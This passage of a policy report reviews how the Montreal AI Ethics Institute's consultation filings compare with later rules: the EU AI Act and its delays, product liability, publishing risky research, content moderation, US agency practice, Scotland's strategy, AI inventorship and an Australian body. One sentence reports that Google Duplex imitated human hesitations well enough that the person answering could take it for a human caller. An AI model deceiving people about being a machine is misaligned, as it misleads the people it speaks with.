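The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires some openness about things like chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other systems alone. The institute lost on its main objection, since a photo-labelling app of the kind it described does not have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. These rules partly address the institute's point about combining modules, but Belfield and colleagues had asked more precisely for the requirements to bind suppliers of multi-purpose AI components as well.

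The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Rules for high-risk uses in areas such as biometrics, education and employment will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The institute wanted these duties to apply to every AI system in Europe, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply even to high-risk systems.

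The amendments left the risk-based design in place, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. They also added new prohibited categories and gave companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The wider legal basis addresses a complaint that some respondents made to the Commission in 2020, that a company could hardly check its data for discrimination if the GDPR stopped it from collecting the data.

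Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. The country must have a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Using biometric identification on recorded footage is legal but classed as high-risk. The Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV.

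Whether the EU did what the institute asked depends on which of the institute's answers you consider. The EU did not ban facial recognition, but it did pass specific legislation, which was the condition in the box the institute ticked. The part of that legislation covering permitted biometric systems won't apply until December 2027.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The institute's comparison with security logs was closer to the final law than the White Paper, which had concentrated on records of how developers built and trained a system. Belfield and colleagues had also asked for logs of a system's operation, in more detail, with flight recorders as their example. Under Article 26, the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the necessary competence,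 training and authority, which matches the institute's advice about token human oversight. Article 14 also says they must be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the term the Cambridge group had used for the habit of deferring to a machine.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation when someone uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to make a decision that seriously affects them. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right would still apply if a token human were involved. A right to negotiate would also require a chance to change the result. That chance still comes from the GDPR and covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this limit in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score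 can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

**Voluntary measures.** The Commission dropped the label. Article 95 instead encourages companies to sign codes of conduct that apply some of the high-risk requirements to other systems, and it mentions environmental sustainability as a possible subject. That overlaps with the aims of SECure, but the article offers neither a certificate for customers to look for nor an economic incentive.

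### Liability

The EU replaced its Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets a court presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Gupta and Lanteigne had listed mental health and systems that change in use among the risks that safety rules should address. But most respondents wanted to revise the directive, so the changes can't be credited to the institute in particular.

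The institute's idea of protecting careful companies has little place in the directive. A manufacturer is liable for a defect no matter how careful it was, unless one of a few defences applies, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

Care would have mattered more under the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new product liability rules do not cover discrimination by itself, so if a bank's software rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, whether the bank or the developer should pay still depends on other laws, mostly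 national ones.

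## What did it ask of other governments and organisations?

The six remaining filings went to the Partnership on AI, the coalition behind the Santa Clara Principles, and public bodies in the United States, Scotland, Australia and the United Nations system. The Partnership, which had run workshops with the institute, gave the clearest acknowledgement by naming it in a paper a year later. It is unclear whether the other recipients credited the institute, so similarities between the filings and their later documents do not establish that it influenced them.

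### Publishing risky AI research

In 2020 the Partnership was considering how researchers should publish AI work that others could misuse, such as a technique for manipulating video. It held two online workshops with the institute, on 13 and 20 May. That September the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) published a report with six recommendations.

The most detailed proposal is a scoring system for peer reviewers, the researchers who check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Each possible risk is weighted by how dangerous it is. Reviewers score each risk from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiply the scores by the weights and add up the results. If the reviewers' average total exceeds a set limit, the publisher can reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter conditions.

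Suppose a paper on face recognition has a surveillance risk with a weight of 3 and a privacy risk with a weight of 1. One reviewer scores them 4 and 2, for a weighted total of 14. Another gives both risks a 2, for a total of 8. The average is 11, so the paper would exceed a limit of 10.

Harmless papers would pass quickly under this system, which resembles one used in cybersecurity. But adding up the risks lets several small ones outweigh a large one. With the same limit, a paper with one catastrophic risk, weighted 5 and scored 2, would pass with a total of 10, while a paper with six trivial risks, each weighted 1 and scored 2, would fail with 12. Averaging the reviewers' scores also gives less weight to a reviewer who has spotted a danger the others missed.

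The institute also wanted publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers, with the reasons, so that outsiders could check for discrimination. Authors who suspected discrimination could "negotiate reconsideration" with a second committee, which echoed the right to negotiate. But a list of papers rejected as dangerous would show malicious readers which ideas to pursue. In the same filing, the institute recommended "strategic silence" about harmful work, which is hard to reconcile with a public list.

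The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) also favoured openness in its critique of Mila's contact-tracing app, urging Mila to release its code and data. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues reported in *COVI White Paper* (2020) that the Canadian government declined to endorse the app and Mila dropped plans to launch it.

The Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021. The paper is presented as a synthesis of themes from the Partnership's meetings and research. A footnote to that description cites "a workshop with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute" and links to the institute's report, but doesn't credit the institute with any particular idea. The same footnote cites small group consultations, a workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS and research into biosecurity and cybersecurity. The paper thanks 29 outside contributors by name, none of whom wrote the institute's report.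 The two organisations also had a continuing relationship, since the institute's *Public Consultations* page lists the Partnership as a partner.

| Subject | MAIEI, September 2020 | Partnership on AI, May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact statements | Required by all conferences and journals | One of several ways for authors to discuss consequences, which reviewers should assess |
| Dangerous papers | Peer reviewers score the risks | A separate panel from several fields reviews them |
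| Thinking ahead | Authors publish expected results and impacts before starting | Research leaders raise possible consequences from the first ideas onwards |
| Who must do more | Authors of riskier papers | Authors of papers that make a larger contribution |
| Rejected papers | A public list with reasons | Not among the six recommendations |
| Negative results | Longer page limits to make room for them | Not among the six recommendations |

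The institute and the Partnership disagreed most about who should judge the danger of research. The Partnership wanted a separate panel because checking whether research is sound and deciding how to limit its harm require different expertise. It also warned that authors would hide risks if admitting them could get a paper rejected. The Partnership's design is better on both points. Under the institute's plan, reviewers would probably begin their scoring with the risks listed in the author's compulsory impact statement, which would give authors a reason to leave risks out.

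The similarities are weak evidence of influence. NeurIPS had already introduced impact statements in 2020, and both documents cite it as the example. The institute had also proposed a special category for research open to misuse, and the Partnership suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with dangerous organisms. But the Partnership cited the Future of Privacy Forum, the OECD and the European Commission's White Paper for early versions of that idea.

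### Content moderation

The Santa Clara Principles began in 2018 as three demands that internet platforms publish the number of posts and accounts they removed, tell the users affected, and let them appeal. Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Reddit, have endorsed them, according to the Santa Clara Principles Coalition (2021). In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation called for comments on a revision. One reason, according to the Santa Clara Principles website, was that platforms were relying more on automated moderation during the pandemic and some had suspended appeals.

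The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) was particularly concerned about how platforms handle users' complaints. Where most users are prejudiced against a minority, they may report its members' posts as offensive. The institute therefore asked platforms to publish how many reported posts they passed to the authorities, how many broke a rule less seriously and how many broke no rule at all. A large number of reported posts that broke no rule could be a sign of harassment. However, the institute asked for a breakdown only by location, so the figures might not reveal a campaign against a minority whose members live among the rest of the population.

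It also wanted platforms to tell users whether software or a person had removed a post, and to name any outside supplier of the software. A user who knows that a tool often misjudges posts about disability, for example, has a better reason to appeal.

The institute's best example concerns downranking, in which a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. In 2016 a US police officer shot Philando Castile, and his girlfriend streamed the aftermath on Facebook. Facebook took the video down and later restored it. If software had quietly downranked it instead, far fewer people would have seen it and there would have been no removal to protest against. The institute wanted the principles to address downranking directly. It conceded in a footnote that leaving such footage online can turn Black suffering into entertainment.

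For false information, the institute preferred prompts that make people think before sharing, rather than removal or downranking. It drew on the philosophers John Stuart Mill and Tom Scanlon to argue that adults should be free to judge claims for themselves unless the claims cause harm. That exception matters because the institute warned in the same filing that false cures for COVID-19 could kill people. The filing suggests reviewing the principles every two years in its summary but every five in its main text.

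The coalition published a second edition in December 2021. According to Ranking Digital Rights (2021), one of the groups that worked on the revision, it explicitly covers paid content, including targeted advertising. According to the Santa Clara Principles website, it also reflects a desire for "cultural competency" in moderation. The institute had asked for both, but the coalition had already raised both topics in the questionnaire the institute was answering. It had asked whether the principles should apply to advertisements, whether they overlooked cultural considerations and what platforms should disclose about moderators' backgrounds.

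The second edition also counts downranking as an enforcement action, as the institute had advised. The institute had preferred a separate set of principles for milder measures such as warning labels and age limits. A heading in the contents list of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021), "Broadening the definition of 'Content Moderation' beyond takedowns and account suspensions", suggests that other respondents wanted a broader approach.

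### A framework for US agencies

The National Security Commission on AI advised the US president and Congress. In 2020 it recommended practices for agencies that build or use AI, and invited comments. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), Gupta praised the commission for going beyond general principles and proposed a framework with four parts, most of them borrowed from software engineering:

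1. **A learning, knowledge and information exchange.** Agencies record which methods they have tried and how well each worked.
2. **The Three Ways of Responsible AI.** Staff hold each other accountable, give fast, visible and accurate feedback, and keep learning.
3. **A risk matrix.** Teams rank problems by likelihood and severity, using data from the exchange.
4. **The right level of complexity.** Developers see a few choices at first and can open more detailed controls if they need them.

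Suppose a benefits agency builds software to sort letters from the public and finds that it misreads letters from people whose first language is not English. Staff record two fixes that failed and one that worked, and tag the record "language" and "bias". An immigration agency starting a similar project subscribes to those tags and receives the record. The immigration agency ranks the problem near the top of its matrix because it is likely and harmful. Its developers start with the fix that worked, and have other settings available if that fix doesn't suit their data. Before launch, the team imagines how the project might fail. Afterwards, it reviews what went wrong and adds the lessons to the exchange.

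The proposal to keep a record of failed fixes is the most practical in the six filings, because agencies often face the same problem separately and the record could save them a lot of time. Gupta also suggested measuring success by how quickly teams detect and deal with ethical problems, much as engineers measure how quickly they restore a website after a fault. But bias is usually harder to notice than a website fault, so a team that never looks for it could appear to do well on this measure.

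Secrecy is a harder problem, because a searchable record of where government AI fails would be valuable to a hostile state. Gupta accepted that agencies must keep some documents private, but wanted them to publish their rules for deciding which. He did not explain how an intelligence agency could share its failures with a benefits office.

In the filing, the institute also asked each agency to name the people in charge of responsible AI, to reward those who report faults and to build systems that staff can safely switch off. It explained the token human problem using the Air France 447 crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and handed control to an unprepared crew. Gupta also recommended working closely with industry and gave Microsoft, his employer, as a good example. He wanted agencies to dispel fears of superintelligence, which he called distant and perhaps unlikely. That advice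 has aged badly, because AI has advanced much faster than he assumed.

The commission published its final report on 1 March 2021, less than seven weeks after the institute filed. The commission urged national security agencies to appoint a senior official for responsible AI, which matches the institute's request for named people in charge. But the report was more than 700 pages long and must have been largely written by January, so the filing had little time to influence it.

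### Scotland's AI strategy

The Scottish government asked for views on the definition, aims and themes of its planned AI strategy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) accepted the proposed definition of AI but wanted a note that comparisons with human intelligence can mislead. Three months earlier, the institute had advised Canada's privacy regulator against defining AI at all. The two positions can be reconciled, because companies can exploit gaps in a legal definition but have little to gain from gaps in a strategy document.

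Its most useful suggestion was that the strategy should give procurement officers, who choose what a public body buys, tools for checking fairness, explaining individual results and inspecting training data. Gupta thought these officers would largely determine whether the strategy met its ethical goals. A council can publish good principles and still buy a biased system because the official comparing bids can't test it. The officers would also need training, and contracts that oblige suppliers to provide access to their data.

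The filing proposed a public authority to audit AI systems, much as tax inspectors audit businesses. Parts of the results would be public, like restaurant hygiene ratings. Such ratings are a clear way to inform people who will never read a technical report, but AI systems are harder to compare than kitchens, which inspectors can all check for the same things. A single grade might hide that a system works well for most people but badly for one group.

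Workshop participants also discussed whether AI systems should have to identify themselves. Google's Duplex, which booked restaurant tables by phone, had imitated human hesitations so well that the person answering could think the caller was human. The filing recommended impact assessments to find out whom a system might disadvantage, and special protection for children.

The government published its strategy in March 2021 under the slogan "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive", and adopted UNICEF's guidance on AI for children. The attention to children matches the institute's filing, but the filing can't have prompted the choice of guidance, because UNICEF published its first draft three months later. The commitment to inclusion isn't evidence of the institute's influence either, because it was already in the government's consultation document, where the institute had praised it.

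### Who is the inventor?

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, held a series of discussions on AI and intellectual property. One question was whether a patent could name an AI system as the inventor. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) said no. Patents exist to encourage people to invest time and money in inventions, and software does not respond to that incentive, just as a self-driving car does not become more careful under the threat of penalty points.

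The institute also argued in the filing that an AI inventor would make responsibility harder to trace. A patent applicant must disclose how the invention works, which an opaque system cannot do, and a company might blame the system for any harm. The institute cited participants in its workshops who believed Uber had settled over a fatal self-driving car crash because it could not find the flaw in its software. This is speculation, and US accident investigators had already identified faults in how the software handled pedestrians.

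The case against naming AI systems as inventors is sound, but the institute was less convincing on which human should own the patent. It wrote that the people who develop an AI system should own the rights. It also compared AI to an inventor's microscope, but a microscope's maker doesn't own what scientists discover with it. If a drug company finds a new medicine using another firm's software, the institute's rule favours the software firm, while its comparison favours the drug company.

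The institute also suggested a new category of patent for inventions made with AI. The AI system would not own these inventions, but others could not freely copy them. The institute did not say in its filing who would own them or for how long. It further suggested making data patentable, so that companies would budget for better data and perhaps pay the people it came from. But the patent would presumably belong to the company that collected the data, and the proposal would not require that company to share the money.

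WIPO's discussions did not produce binding rules. Months before the institute filed, the European and British patent offices had refused applications naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, so the institute was defending a rule that both offices already applied.

### A new body for Australia

In 2019 the Australian Human Rights Commission and the World Economic Forum asked whether Australia needed a central organisation to promote responsible innovation in AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended public consultation, a large budget, and a network of experts based in existing organisations. The network was meant to keep the new body from repeating those organisations' work. The institute wanted detailed advice for each industry alongside ethical priorities common to all of them.

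In this filing, the institute warned about partial certificates, as it later did to the OPC. Its example was ISO 27001, an information security standard. A separate document lists which of a company's systems the assessors examined, but companies usually show it only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

In its final report, published in May 2021, the Commission recommended an independent AI Safety Commissioner to advise the government and help existing regulators build expertise. That matches the institute's advice to work through existing organisations. The Commission itself had proposed a central body, and the institute had only commented on how one should work if Australia created it.
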